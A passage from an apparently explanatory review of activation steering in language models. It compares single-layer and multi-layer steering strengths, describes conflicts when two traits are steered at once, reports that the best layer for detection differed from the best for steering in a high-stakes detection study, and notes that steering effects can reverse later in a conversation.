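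Comparing single-layer and multi-layer steering fairly requires adjusting the strength of the intervention. Additions to the residual stream accumulate, so adding the same vector at five layers pushes the later activations about five times as far as adding it at one. In the experiment with the safety classifier, the best strength was 9.0 for one layer and 0.7 for all layers.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt and found that vectors trained for a single layer were nearly perpendicular to those trained for all layers together. Vectors trained together can each produce part of the effect that a single-layer vector must produce alone. Copying a good single-layer vector to every layer therefore doesn't properly test multi-layer steering.

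Using several layers can also cause problems when steering two traits at once. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) suggests that placing the two traits' steering vectors at different layers can amplify both and make the text incoherent. Placing them at the same layer gave more coherent text, but one trait tended to dominate.

The best layer for detection may not be the best for steering. Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes conversations best at layer 20 of 32, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. They steered five neighbouring layers because the effect was spread over them, and did not report a one-layer comparison. On real conversations, their strongest intervention strongly affected whether the model classified a conversation as high-stakes, but barely changed the model's own replies, which moved from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. Lampinen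 and colleagues found that steering effects can also reverse later in a conversation, so a test on short prompts may not predict what the same vector does in use.
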